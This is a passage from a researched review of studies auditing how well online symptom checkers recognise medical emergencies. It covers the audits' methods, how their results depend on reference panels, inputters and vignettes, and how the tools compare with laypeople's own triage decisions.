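| Ceney and colleagues | February–March 2020 | 10 | 71% |
| Schmieding and colleagues | June–December 2020 | 17 of 22 | 57% |

Ceney and colleagues were worried that the tools' advice became less safe as cases became more urgent. They counted advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the reference answer, and on this measure the tools scored 100% for self-care cases, 87% for non-urgent cases and about 71% for both urgent cases and emergencies. Much of this pattern follows from the definition. No advice can be less urgent than self-care, so a self-care case can't receive unsafe advice, and the more urgent a case is, the more ways there are to under-triage it. The figure for emergencies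 is worrying even without the comparison.

Taken together, the audits make it likely that the tools available around 2020 missed more of these emergencies than those of 2015, but the size of the increase is uncertain. A miss rate of 30% fits the British results, and 43% fits the Berlin results. Even 30% would be one and a half times the 2015 rate.

### The right disease and the wrong urgency

The tools seem to have become a little better at diagnosis while getting worse at detecting emergencies, so a failure to recognize illnesses does not seem to explain the decline. In the Berlin study the median app listed the correct diagnosis first in 45.5% of cases, against 35.5% in 2015, and six of the seven diagnostic tools that were in both samples had improved.

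Schmieding and colleagues therefore checked whether a tool's urgency advice was correct when it had listed the correct diagnosis first. The advice was wrong in more than a third of these cases.

| Results with the correct diagnosis listed first | 2015 audit | Australian audit | 2020 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 151 | 125 | 234 |
| Wrong urgency | 57 (38%) | 58 (46%) | 88 (38%) |
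| Too urgent | 52 | 34 | 46 |
| Not urgent enough | 5 | 24 | 42 |

The share of wrong answers was the same in 2015 and 2020, but in 2020 far more of the errors were under-triage. Among correctly diagnosed cases, 5 of 151 (3%) got advice that was not urgent enough in 2015, compared with 42 of 234 (18%) in 2020 and 19% in the Australian audit. These numbers cover under-triage at every level, not only missed emergencies. Still, they support the idea that the threshold moved, because a failure to recognize the disease cannot explain under-triage in cases where the tool had named it.

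Schmieding and colleagues suggest that a tool can get the diagnosis right but the urgency wrong, even though diagnosis is harder, because developers may have assigned the wrong urgency to some diseases. The link between diagnosis and advice was visible when Hill and colleagues tested Buoy Health with an appendicitis vignette. The tool offered several diagnoses, each with its own advice, from self-care for a rotavirus infection to the emergency department for appendicitis. In a tool of this kind, someone has to decide how urgent each disease is, and one wrong entry affects every user who gets that diagnosis.

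The same disease can also be more urgent in one person than in another. Most people with asthma need an occasional doctor's appointment, but someone having a severe attack needs an ambulance. A program that stores a single urgency level for asthma will be wrong about one of them, so programs also have to judge how ill the person is.

Differences between countries' health systems may account for some apparent errors. Schmieding and colleagues accept this for less urgent cases but doubt that it explains the errors about emergencies, because they expect countries to differ little on what counts as an emergency. In their data, 24 of the 88 wrong answers were about whether a case needed emergency care, compared with 29 of 57 in the 2015 data.

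Users can't judge a tool's urgency advice by how well it names diseases. Schmieding and colleagues tested whether apps with better diagnoses also gave better triage advice. Diagnostic accuracy explained about 2% of the variation in triage accuracy between apps in the 2015 data, 18% in the Australian data and less than 1% in their own.

### Eye emergencies

General audits contain few emergencies of any one kind, so a tool could do reasonably well in them and still fail badly in one area of medicine. In *Accuracy of a Popular Online Symptom Checker for Ophthalmic Diagnoses*, Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) tested WebMD on 42 vignettes of eye problems. On a single day in October 2017, people with and without medical training typed in the main symptoms without knowing the diagnosis.

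WebMD's urgency advice was right in 21 of the 24 non-emergency cases (88%) but in only 7 of the 18 emergencies (39%). It missed the other 11, a higher share than in any of the general audits. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% is wide, from 14% to 64%, and a study of one website is weak evidence about others.

Shen and colleagues' scoring method helps explain the result. They used the urgency that WebMD attached to the first diagnosis on its list, which was correct in only 11 of the 42 cases. If the list begins with a harmless condition, the advice will usually be non-urgent, even when a dangerous condition appears further down. A worried user who reads the whole list might do better than the score suggests, but one who stops at the first entry would not.

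Such mistakes can delay care. The American Medical Association's *Symptom-checking health app often wrong in diagnosing eye problems* gives the example of a detached retina, which the tool might not diagnose correctly. A much newer version of NHS 111 online also under-triaged an eye emergency. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small 2025 test, included five emergencies, and the service sent four of them to an emergency department. For the fifth, acute angle closure glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise of pressure in the eye, it recommended a call with a nurse. The nurse might well have corrected the mistake, so this was a milder miss than most of those in the 2020 audits.

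### What the systematic reviews concluded

Health services tend to rely more on systematic reviews than on single audits, because a systematic review gathers all the studies on a question according to fixed rules. The reviews of symptom checkers reached less alarming conclusions about emergencies than the 2020 audits did, partly because of when the reviews were published.

Chambers and colleagues reviewed 27 studies published up to April 2018. Six reported on safety, and none of them identified a problem. Because several of the studies were small or short, and one had tested only students, the reviewers described this as a lack of evidence of harm, not evidence that the tools were safe. They judged the findings on triage inconsistent, but concluded that the tools tended to be more cautious than doctors and nurses. In a Dutch study, for example, a web-based system told 85% of its users to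 see a doctor.

Even then, there were exceptions to the averages. Chambers and colleagues include a study of abdominal pain in which three symptom checkers rated 39% of the cases as more serious than the physicians did, but 30% as less serious.

Chambers and colleagues thought that the tools' caution might limit the harm from their poor diagnoses, since a wrong diagnosis matters less when a tool sends nearly everyone to a doctor. This argument was sensible on the evidence of 2018, but it is much weaker if the tools of 2020 sent little more than half of the emergencies to emergency care. By 2020 England had already made NHS 111 online available nationally, a decision that Chambers and colleagues said was made amid uncertainty about its effects.

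Wallace and colleagues searched up to February 2021 and included ten studies, in which average triage accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. They concluded that relying on symptom checkers could pose "significant patient safety hazards", and were especially concerned that different tools gave different advice for the same case.

The 90% at the top of that range comes from a 2020 comparison of eight apps by Ada Health and a university group. As Gilbert and colleagues explain, the comparison counted advice as safe if it was no more than one level too relaxed on a six-level scale, so the figure does not measure exact agreement with the reference answer. By the same rule, the tools Hill and colleagues tested would have scored about 90% for emergencies instead of 63%, because most of the tools' misses were one level too low.

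Only three of the ten studies in the review reported emergencies separately. In the 2015 audit and the Australian one, the tools were correct more often on emergencies than on non-emergency cases (80% against 55%, and 63% against 30%). In the eye study they were correct much less often on emergencies (39% against 88%). The comparison is less informative than it looks because the first two studies counted advice as correct only if it matched the right one of several triage levels. Most of the Australian tools sent at most a small share of non-urgent cases to hospital, even though only 30% of the advice on those cases was counted as correct.

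Neither review included the Berlin repeat, which appeared in May 2022. Riboli-Sasco and colleagues searched only up to February 2022, so they missed it too, though they did include Ceney and colleagues' audit. Even without the Berlin results, they questioned the common view that symptom checkers err on the side of caution. Nine of their 14 studies had looked at the direction of errors. Five of these found a tendency to over-triage, but five reported under-triage, which the reviewers called concerning because it could delay care. They asked for agreement on an acceptable rate of under-triage, since no standard existed.

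## How much does an audit's result depend on its method?

The four large audits found correct advice in 57% to 80% of emergency tests, although three of them (the 2015, British and Berlin audits) shared 44 vignettes. The tools changed between audits, but so did the doctors, the people entering the cases and the scoring rules. Other researchers have since tried to measure how much each of these choices can change a result.

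### Whose answer counts as correct

Someone has to decide the correct urgency level for each vignette, and doctors often disagree. El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) measured this disagreement in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance*. A group from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British GPs, wrote 139 vignettes and gave each a triage level. Three independent GPs judged the same vignettes without seeing the College's answers. According to Stewart, in *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers*, the GPs and the College group disagreed about urgency in 26% of cases.

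| Level of care | RCGP | GP 1 | GP 2 | GP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 32 | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Primary care | 85 | 72 | 86 | 41 |
| Self-care | 22 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| No answer | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the gap comes from the instructions. The College chose the urgency of the most likely illness, while the GPs had to go by the most severe one they had listed. El-Osta and colleagues give the example of symptoms that could mean, from most to least likely, indigestion, inflamed rib cartilage or a heart attack. The College would assign the urgency of indigestion, and the GPs that of a heart attack.

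The GPs all had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain why one found 38 emergencies and the third found 83. A tool that sent exactly the College's 32 emergencies to hospital would have a sensitivity of 100% by the College's answers and at most 39% by the third GP's.

An audit with several doctors also needs a rule for combining their opinions. Suppose three doctors judge 20 vignettes. They agree that three are emergencies, and each doctor picks one more that the other two would send to a GP. A tool sends the three agreed emergencies and one of the disputed cases to hospital.

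| | Majority opinion is correct | Most urgent opinion is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies among the 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Emergencies sent to hospital | 3 | 4 |
| Emergencies missed | 0 | 2 |
| Sensitivity for emergencies | 100% | 67% |
| Other cases sent to hospital | 1 | 0 |

A symptom checker's advice stays the same whichever reference answer an audit uses. Making the reference answer more urgent can turn over-triage into a correct answer, or a correct answer into under-triage, but never the reverse. An audit that uses the most urgent opinion on its panel will therefore count at least as many under-triage errors as one that uses the majority view, and usually more. That may be a sensible choice if the aim is to prevent deaths, but the under-triage rate then partly depends on how cautious the panel's most cautious doctor is.

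El-Osta and colleagues listed the conditions that the doctors had named most often and used the urgency of the most severe one. This gave 34 emergencies, compared with the College's 32. Using the most urgent opinion instead would have given at least 83.

Healthily, a symptom checker whose maker funded the study, had a triage accuracy of 43% by the College's answers and 62% by the combined ones. The 19-point rise probably exaggerates the effect of changing the doctors. In the published results, 127 of the 556 scored tests count as having no advice under the College's answers but only 14 do under the combined ones, and this number should not depend on the doctors' opinions. Without these tests, Healthily's accuracy is 56% by the College's answers and 63% by the combined ones.

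The published paper covers only Healthily, but an early draft also covered Ada and Babylon's tool, with only one inputter for each. Unlike Healthily's score, Ada's fell, from 61% by the College's answers to 42% by the combined ones, so Ada beat Healthily on the first set and lost to it on the second. El-Osta and colleagues suggested this was because Ada based its urgency advice on the most likely illness, as the College did, while Healthily based it on the most severe.

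### Who types the case in

Six people without a medical background, two laypeople and four research assistants, typed the 139 vignettes into Healthily. They agreed moderately on triage overall (a kappa of 0.48) but only weakly on the emergencies (0.29).

Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, looked for the causes using 114 of the same vignettes. Most of the researchers worked for Healthily. Groups of three testers entered every case, and each group had different instructions.

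| Instructions to the testers | All three got the same triage level | All three got the same top diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 114 (42%) | 36 (32%) |
| Enter a prescribed main complaint | 68 (60%) | 62 (54%) |
| Also decline any symptom not in the vignette | 73 (64%) | 73 (64%) |

Some of the triage disagreements were small, because the scale had nine categories and treated a GP visit within 12 hours as different from one within 48. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of main complaint. Without instructions, the three testers picked the same complaint in only 21 of the 114 cases, even allowing for synonyms. When they repeated the exercise about six months later, each tester got the same triage level as before for only 50–60% of the vignettes, though Healthily may have updated the tool in between.

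Testers got different results even when given strict instructions. In the group with the most rules, the tool's diagnostic accuracy was 44%, 51% or 57%, depending on the tester. Human error was partly responsible, as all three testers entered the case exactly as written in only 35 of the 114 vignettes. An audit with one tester would have reported only one of these scores and could not have shown the variation.

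Using several testers helps, but the audit then needs a rule for combining their results. The three testers got the right diagnosis for 51% of vignettes on average. Counting a vignette as solved if at least one tester got it right raises the figure to 63%.

The 2020 repeat of the 2015 audit relied on one inputter, and these figures give a rough idea of how much that could have affected its result. The share of emergencies given correct advice fell by 22 percentage points between the two audits, while Meczner and colleagues' best and worst testers differed by 13 points. The repeat also covered many apps, not one. An unlucky choice of inputter could therefore explain part of the fall but probably not all of it. The comparison is loose because the 13-point gap was in diagnosis, not advice, and El-Osta and colleagues' inputters disagreed most about emergencies.

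Symptom checkers also ask questions that the vignettes do not answer. Healthily required testers to say whether a cough was dry or productive, even when the vignette mentioned only a cough. El-Osta and colleagues told their inputters to assume that every patient was a non-smoker who took no medication and had no history of heart disease, asthma or cancer. Those assumptions suited their vignettes, which described people without long-term illnesses, but using them for all vignettes would make patients look healthier than they are and so make under-triage more likely.

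Guesses can also have the opposite effect. One vignette described a patient with several sexual partners but did not mention protection, and all of Meczner and colleagues' testers answered that the sex was unprotected.

In most of the studies Wallace and colleagues reviewed, clinicians rather than patients entered the information. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, which also used physicians, acknowledges that they are more likely than patients to infer missing details correctly and may understand the terminology better. Audits in which clinicians enter the symptoms may therefore overstate how well a tool works for the public. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* raises the same concern about vignette studies in general, since laypeople vary a good deal in how they enter symptoms. Patients do, however, know details of their own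 symptoms that a clinician may have to guess, such as whether a cough is dry.

Some audits found much closer agreement, including 91.5% in Ceney and colleagues' study and a kappa of 0.9 in the 2015 audit. Meczner and colleagues note that the 2015 check covered only some of the vignettes. They also suspect that inputters in the high-agreement studies may have followed rules similar to their own strictest ones, but most papers do not describe the rules their inputters used.

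### Urgency levels and missing cases

An audit with more urgency levels gives a tool more ways to be wrong. The Australian tools were right on 63% of emergencies, but the figure would have been about 90% if errors of one level did not count. In their 2026 guidelines, Kopka and Feufel suggest analysing the results more than once, first counting advice to see a doctor within a day as non-emergency care and then counting it as emergency care. The difference between the two results would show how many emergency patients a tool sends to a doctor within a day instead of to hospital.

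Adding percentages from different groups of cases can also mislead. El-Osta and colleagues report that Healthily's advice was unsafe 28.6% of the time, and Stewart repeats the figure as a share of all cases. It is actually the sum of the error rates for emergency tests (33 of 136, or 24.3%) and primary care tests (15 of 348, or 4.3%). Across all 556 tests, there were 48 under-triage errors, or 8.6%. For emergencies, the relevant rate is 24.3%, which is close to the 29% that Ceney and colleagues found for British tools.

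Most tools also refuse some cases. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* tested six tools on 400 vignettes. On K Health, 18 vignettes could not be entered because the app did not list the main complaint, and 35 because it accepted only adults.

Suppose a tool refuses to assess five of 15 emergencies and correctly identifies nine of the other ten. Its sensitivity is 90% if the audit excludes the refusals and 60% if it counts them as failures. Both figures are defensible, because a refusal gives no false reassurance but also doesn't send the patient to hospital. Kopka and Feufel recommend reporting both a tool's accuracy and the share of cases it could assess.

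Rankings become distorted when a tool refuses to assess the harder cases. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, correct for this with a "capability comparison score" that accounts for the difficulty of each tool's cases. Kopka's group had earlier applied it to the 2015 audit, in which only two of the 15 triage tools assessed every vignette. Symptomate had ranked fifth, with nine correct answers out of 14, but its cases were much easier than average, and it fell to eleventh on the adjusted score.

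### When companies test their own tools

A company that tests its own product makes most of these choices itself. In 2018 Babylon said its tool had beaten the average doctor on part of the RCGP's exam, and it published an internal study in support. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied in the Lancet that the study did not show convincingly that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse.

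In the later journal version, Baker and colleagues also tested the system on 30 of the 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit. They left out conditions beyond the system's scope, including children's illnesses, skin problems and tetanus, which was one of the 15 emergencies. The system listed the right condition among its top three in 29 of the 30 cases (97%), compared with an average of 90% for three doctors. The doctors put the right condition first slightly more often (75% against 70%).

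*A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* compared MidasMed with six other tools and likewise left out conditions that MidasMed did not yet cover. This is a reasonable way to test how well a program handles the conditions it covers, but it is less informative about how well the program would work for members of the public, who don't know which conditions it leaves out.

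Babylon did far worse in a test led by a competitor, Ada Health. The study, published in 2020, compared eight apps and seven GPs on 200 vignettes. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* describes it as having support from outside experts, including Fraser. According to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away*, accuracy in suggesting conditions was just over 82% for the GPs, just over 70% for Ada and about 32% for Babylon.

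Babylon scored 97% in its own test and 32% in its rival's for naming the right condition among its top three suggestions. The tests used different vignettes and also handled unanswered cases differently. In the rival's test, Babylon suggested conditions for only about half of the 200 vignettes, and the rest were counted as failures. It was right in about 62% of the cases it did answer.

The apps did much better on urgency. Ada gave safe advice in 97% of cases, the same as the GPs' average. Symptomate reached 98% and Babylon 95%, but Buoy and K Health reached only about 80%. The researchers counted advice as safe even if it was one level off, and the apps' figures cover only the cases in which they gave advice, so a 97% safety score doesn't mean that an app missed only 3% of emergencies.

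Ada did well in a test that the company ran itself, which is a reason for suspicion, but the result has some outside support. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* notes that Ada also performed well in Ceney and colleagues' audit, which was independent of the company.

Researchers also choose how to describe a result. Healthily missed almost a quarter of the emergency tests, yet El-Osta and colleagues concluded that it was "generally working at a safe level of probable risk". The company had no role in the study's design or analysis, and the researchers published their figures, so readers can reach a different conclusion.

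### Do the vignettes test the right thing?

Researchers can check the vignettes themselves using test theory, the statistics behind exams and psychological questionnaires. One measure, item difficulty, is the share of tools that solve a vignette. Another, the item-total correlation, shows whether the tools that solve a given vignette also tend to do well on the rest. A value near zero means that the vignette is a poor indicator of a tool's overall ability, and a negative value means that weaker tools are more likely to get it right. Test designers usually want a correlation of at least 0.2.

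Kopka's group applied these measures to the two best-known sets of vignettes, and many vignettes scored poorly. The group could calculate the correlation for 41 vignettes from the 2015 audit, and it was negative for 12 of them. It was also negative for 18 of 45 vignettes from the Australian audit. None of the 15 emergency vignettes from 2015 had a correlation as high as 0.2.

The emergencies may still have been good test cases. When the group compared each vignette only with others of the same urgency, nearly all of the 2015 vignettes reached 0.2. A tool that recognizes one emergency tends to recognize others, but this is a poor guide to how it handles a cold, because a very cautious tool will do well on emergencies and badly on colds. The finding is a strong argument against ranking tools by overall triage accuracy, and it supports reporting emergencies separately.

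Selecting vignettes by test theory can also remove cases that a safety audit needs. In 2024, Kopka and Feufel cut a set of 45 vignettes by 40%, dropping those that correlated negatively with overall performance and then keeping the ones that best predicted it. Symptom checkers' overall accuracy on the shorter set correlated almost perfectly with their accuracy on the full one (0.995). But the full set contained only two emergencies, and the version for symptom checkers kept just one. An emergency that the better tools miss would correlate negatively with overall performance, so this method would drop it, even though a safety audit should include it.

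### Patients' own words

Most vignettes describe textbook patients. Clinicians write them with the diagnosis in mind, and some describe problems that people would rarely look up in a symptom checker. Kopka and Feufel give the example of recurrent mouth ulcers, which most people recognize if they have had them before.

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, built a set of vignettes from real requests for help. They collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer medical questions, and drew posts at random until they had 45 from people who had new symptoms and had not yet seen a doctor about them. They also matched the mix of complaints to what people type into a symptom checker. They edited the posts only to correct typing errors and standardize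 units. Two doctors set the reference answers.

Two graduate students then entered the posts into 12 symptom checkers. The researchers compared the results with those for the original vignettes in the 2020 repeat of the 2015 audit.

| Correct advice | Patients' own words | 2015 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 68% | 49% |
| Emergency | 75% | 54% |
| Non-emergency | 76% | 61% |
| Self-care | 47% | 32% |

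These figures suggest that textbook vignettes make symptom checkers look worse than they are, but the tests differed in other ways too. For the new vignettes, the researchers counted a case as solved if either student got the right answer, while the older figures came from one person entering the cases. In Meczner and colleagues' study, the same rule raised the score by about 13 points. The tests also took place more than three years apart, so the tools may have changed.

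The result for emergencies is especially weak because it rests on only two vignettes, each run on 12 tools. The tools gave the right advice in 18 of the 24 tests, and the difference from the older vignettes was not statistically significant.

The choice of vignettes also changed the ranking. Drugs.com came first on the 2015 vignettes and joint seventh on the new ones, while NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first. Most of the scores were close together, so some of these changes could be due to chance, but a health service would probably have chosen a different tool depending on which ranking it used.

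Two emergencies in 45 vignettes may be a realistic proportion, but two are far too few to measure how often tools miss emergencies. At that rate, an audit would need about 340 vignettes to include 15 emergencies. *A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a way around this. It draws its vignettes from nationwide triage records and criticizes existing sets for lacking population weights, which show how many real patients each case represents. With such weights, an audit could include many emergencies and still estimate how many people a tool would fail in practice.

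### A common standard

The 2026 guidelines, which Kopka and Feufel call the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), try to settle many of these choices in advance. Researchers should:

- say which decision and which group of users the test is about, and draw the vignettes from real cases of that kind
- have two panels of doctors judge the cases separately and then agree on the answers
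- use at least 45 vignettes, after removing those that fail the test-theory checks
- have at least two people enter every case by a written protocol, choosing "not sure" when the vignette doesn't give the answer
- report how far the inputters agreed, and give accuracy for each urgency level as well as overall

Kopka and Feufel acknowledge that the minimum of 45 cases is a practical figure that one person can manage. It is not based on a calculation of how many cases a reliable result needs.

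One of SCARF's rules could hide under-triage. When inputters get different advice for the same case, SCARF recommends using the most common answer. In Kopka and Feufel's example, two inputters receive emergency advice and one receives self-care advice, so the result counts as "emergency". If they were three patients with the same illness, one would have been told to stay at home. For emergencies, an audit should also report how often any inputter received advice that was not urgent enough.

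Kopka and Feufel do not yet know how to build a reliable set of atypical cases, such as a heart attack without chest pain, because doctors may not agree on the right answers. They also say that SCARF takes more work than the 2015 procedure and may not be feasible for every study.

### Why researchers still use vignettes

El-Osta and colleagues conclude that vignettes are "largely unsuitable" for measuring the performance of symptom checkers. But unlike a study of patients, a vignette audit can present the same stroke case to 20 tools in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk. Meczner and colleagues add that clinical trials are expensive, often small, and usually take place in clinics, so they can miss people who use a tool at home and decide not to seek care. A company may also update its tool several times before a trial is finished.

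Vignette audits also don't need the company's cooperation, since anyone can type cases into a public website. They are easy to repeat if the researchers publish their vignettes, but Wallace and colleagues found that, of the studies they reviewed, only the 2015 and Australian audits had. Because the 2015 cases were public, the Berlin researchers could rerun them and Kopka's group could find fault with them.

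Many of the flaws matter less when an audit compares tools than when it estimates how often one tool fails. A strict panel of doctors raises the miss rate of every tool it judges, so the gap between a tool that catches 40% of emergencies and one that catches 90% is unlikely to come from the panel alone. But the panel's strictness can distort a single figure, such as the 43% of emergencies missed in 2020. For such estimates, El-Osta and colleagues want researchers to check the results against real patients and their GPs instead of relying on vignettes alone.

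## Do people judge emergencies better without a symptom checker?

A miss rate alone doesn't show whether a symptom checker does harm. A tool that misses 30% of emergencies may help users who would have missed 40% without it. If they would have missed only 10%, it may lead some of them not to go to hospital. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should test a symptom checker against what its users would have decided without it, just as they test a new medicine against a placebo.

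### Ninety-one adults and the 2015 cases

In March 2020, Schmieding and colleagues recruited 91 American adults with no professional medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each participant classified all 45 vignettes from the 2015 audit as emergency, non-emergency or self-care. The team kept the original reference answers but replaced medical terms with everyday words, such as "runny nose" for "rhinorrhea". Participants received $4, plus a $3 bonus if they did at least as well as the average tool had in 2015, and 56 earned the bonus.

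| Correct level of care | 91 laypeople | 15 tools in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| Non-emergency | 68.4% | 58.5% |
| Self-care | 46.7% | 30.6% |
| All cases | 60.9% | 58.0% |

The participants and the tools had almost the same overall scores, but the tools were clearly better at emergencies. Of the 15 emergencies, the average participant missed about five and the average tool about three. The tools' caution also led to many more false alarms. They sent 24.7% of the self-care cases to emergency care, compared with 4.1% for the participants. Without the four tools that never recommended self-care, the tools' figure was still 18.1%.

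The average across the 15 tools hides large differences between them, and users consult only one. None of the 91 participants did better overall than the Harvard guide, the best tool of 2015, while 90 did better than Healthwise. The Harvard guide was no longer online by the time the comparison appeared.

People and tools also tended to get different cases wrong. Within each urgency level, the share of participants who got a vignette right had little or no relationship to the share of tools that did. This is encouraging, because a second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from your own. If the errors were independent, a participant and a 2015 tool would both miss only about 6% of emergencies (32.5% × 19.4%). But to get the full benefit, someone would have to go to hospital whenever either they thought it necessary or the tool advised it, and so would act on the false alarms of both.

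A vignette is easier to judge than one's own illness because its writer has already picked out the symptoms that matter, but harder because reading about back pain is very different from having it. Schmieding and colleagues think their results may apply best to people deciding for someone else, as up to half of those who look up health information online do. The study's participants were also better educated than the American population, and 60% were men.

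### The median layperson and the apps of 2020

The 2020 repeat of the audit used the same vignettes, so the newer apps can also be compared with the 91 participants. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compares them on deciding whether a case needs emergency care.

| Emergency or not (medians) | Apps in 2015 | Apps in 2020 | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.7% | 51.9% | 73.3% |
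| Specificity | 82.1% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 80.0% | 82.2% |

The median layperson recognized 11 of the 15 emergencies, but the average was lower, at 67.5%, because some participants did very badly. Laypeople were less cautious than the apps of 2015 but more cautious than those of 2020. A typical 2015 app would therefore have directed users to hospital more often than their own judgement did, and a typical 2020 app less often.

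Only four of the 22 apps tested in 2020 (Mayo, Ada, Isabel and Healthwise) beat the median layperson on all three of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. An app could catch every emergency and still fail this test by raising slightly more false alarms than the median layperson. The best quarter of apps caught at least 78% of the emergencies, so a few more than four were probably better at this than the median layperson.

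Five different apps beat the median layperson on the other decision, whether to see a health professional at all. No app did so on both decisions, so someone who wanted the best advice in 2020 would have needed one app to judge whether a case was an emergency and another to judge whether they could stay at home.

### Who misses emergencies, and how sure they are

Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, analysed the 91 participants' answers in more detail. Laypeople were very cautious about whether to see a professional, recognizing 90.5% of the cases that needed one but also choosing one for more than half of the self-care cases. They were much less cautious about emergencies, missing 32.5% of them while wrongly sending only about 10% of the other cases to emergency care. Their typical mistake was therefore to choose a doctor's visit for a case that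 needed emergency care or only self-care.

Men missed 37.8% of the emergencies and women 24.4%. Age and education did not clearly affect how cautious people were. Kopka and colleagues point out that men would therefore gain more from a cautious symptom checker, although women seem to use the tools more.

The participants also rated how certain they were of each answer. They were right in 62.5% of the cases where they felt certain and 52.9% of those where they didn't, so certainty was a weak guide to accuracy. Because they felt certain most of the time, they were certain in 79% of all their errors and about 75% of their under-triage errors. This limits what even a perfect symptom checker could do, since someone who is sure that their chest pain is indigestion has little reason to use one.

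### How stable is the comparison?

Estimates of how well laypeople triage depend on the vignettes and the scoring as much as estimates for the tools do. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024) gave 198 Americans a random 20 each from a set of 45 Reddit posts, and tested 12 symptom checkers on the same set. The participants recognized 78.6% of the emergencies and the tools 75.0%, but with only two emergencies in the set, the difference doesn't clearly favor either. The tools did better on self-care cases, with 46.8% against 34.6% for the participants. Kopka and colleagues conclude that people need more help recognizing when they can stay at home than recognizing emergencies, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2015 vignettes suggest.

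The scoring can change the figure even more. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 American adults to judge one vignette each. They scored 87.0% of the answers to the emergency cases as correct, but their main analysis accepted "see a doctor within a day" as a correct answer for an emergency. A systematic review by Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, gives a range of 57.5% to 78.6% for laypeople judging emergencies, based on three studies. The other two studies found 67.5% and 78.6%, so 57.5% must be Levine and Mehrotra's result when only emergency care counts as correct.

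Across the studies in the review, laypeople recognized an average of 67.9% of emergencies, and symptom checkers recognized 74.5%. That gap is small compared with the range among the tools, from 57% to 100%. Most of the studies also tested only people or only tools, on different cases. The tools may therefore be slightly better than people or no better.

In a Canadian study, *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021) compared a tool they had developed with the choices patients had actually made. They had 581 patients enter their symptoms in the waiting rooms of emergency departments and family practices, without showing them the tool's advice. The patients had chosen the right place to go in 58% of cases, while the tool was right in 73%. But only ten patients had an emergency. The tool recognized all ten, and nine of them had already chosen to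 go to hospital. Because the study recruited patients in waiting rooms, it missed the most dangerous mistakes, those of people who wrongly stayed at home.

### When a tool helps and when it harms

A symptom checker can only change what happens to someone if it disagrees with them and they change their mind. Let *p* be the chance that a user recognizes an emergency alone, *s* the tool's sensitivity for emergencies, and *c* the chance that a user who gets contrary advice follows it. Assume that the tool and the user make unrelated errors, and that users are equally willing to change their minds in either direction. The tool then rescues a share (1 − *p*) × *s* × *c* of emergencies, where the user was wrong and the tool right. It spoils a share *p* × (1 − *s*) × *c*, where the user was right and the tool wrong. The difference simplifies to:

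change in the share of emergencies recognized = *c* × (*s* − *p*)

On these assumptions, a tool helps with emergencies only if it recognizes them better than its user does. Greater trust in the tool increases its effect, whether helpful or harmful. If 30% of users follow advice that contradicts their own judgment, the median app of 2015 would raise the median layperson's sensitivity to emergencies by about four percentage points, while the median app of 2020 would lower it by about six.

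Experiments differ widely in how often people follow advice that contradicts their own judgment. In the study by Levine and Mehrotra, 5,000 participants gave a first answer, searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes, and then answered again. Only 12.8% changed their triage decision, 6.6% from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right, and overall accuracy stayed at about 74%. The participants used ordinary websites, which may have supported whatever they already believed.

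In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (2022), Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues showed 494 Americans a mock symptom checker that always contradicted their first answer, and 77.7% of them switched. Of the 34 people who had said they were 100% certain, 19 switched. However, the only test case was athlete's foot, for which the researchers considered either seeing a doctor or treating it at home acceptable. People may well change their minds more easily about an itchy foot than about whether to call an ambulance.

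### Deciding with Ada or ChatGPT

The most direct test so far is a randomized trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In March 2024, 600 adults living in Germany each read one of 27 cases taken from the Reddit posts and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a results screen for that case from either the symptom checker Ada or ChatGPT, and chose again. The researchers had typed in the symptoms beforehand. For Ada, three people had entered every case separately, and participants saw the majority result.

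| Correct decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Non-emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions, mainly because more of them recognized that they could treat the problem at home. For emergencies, the percentage of correct answers rose considerably with both Ada and ChatGPT, but neither increase was statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 22 people with an emergency case, so the gains amount to about four more correct answers with Ada and five more with ChatGPT.

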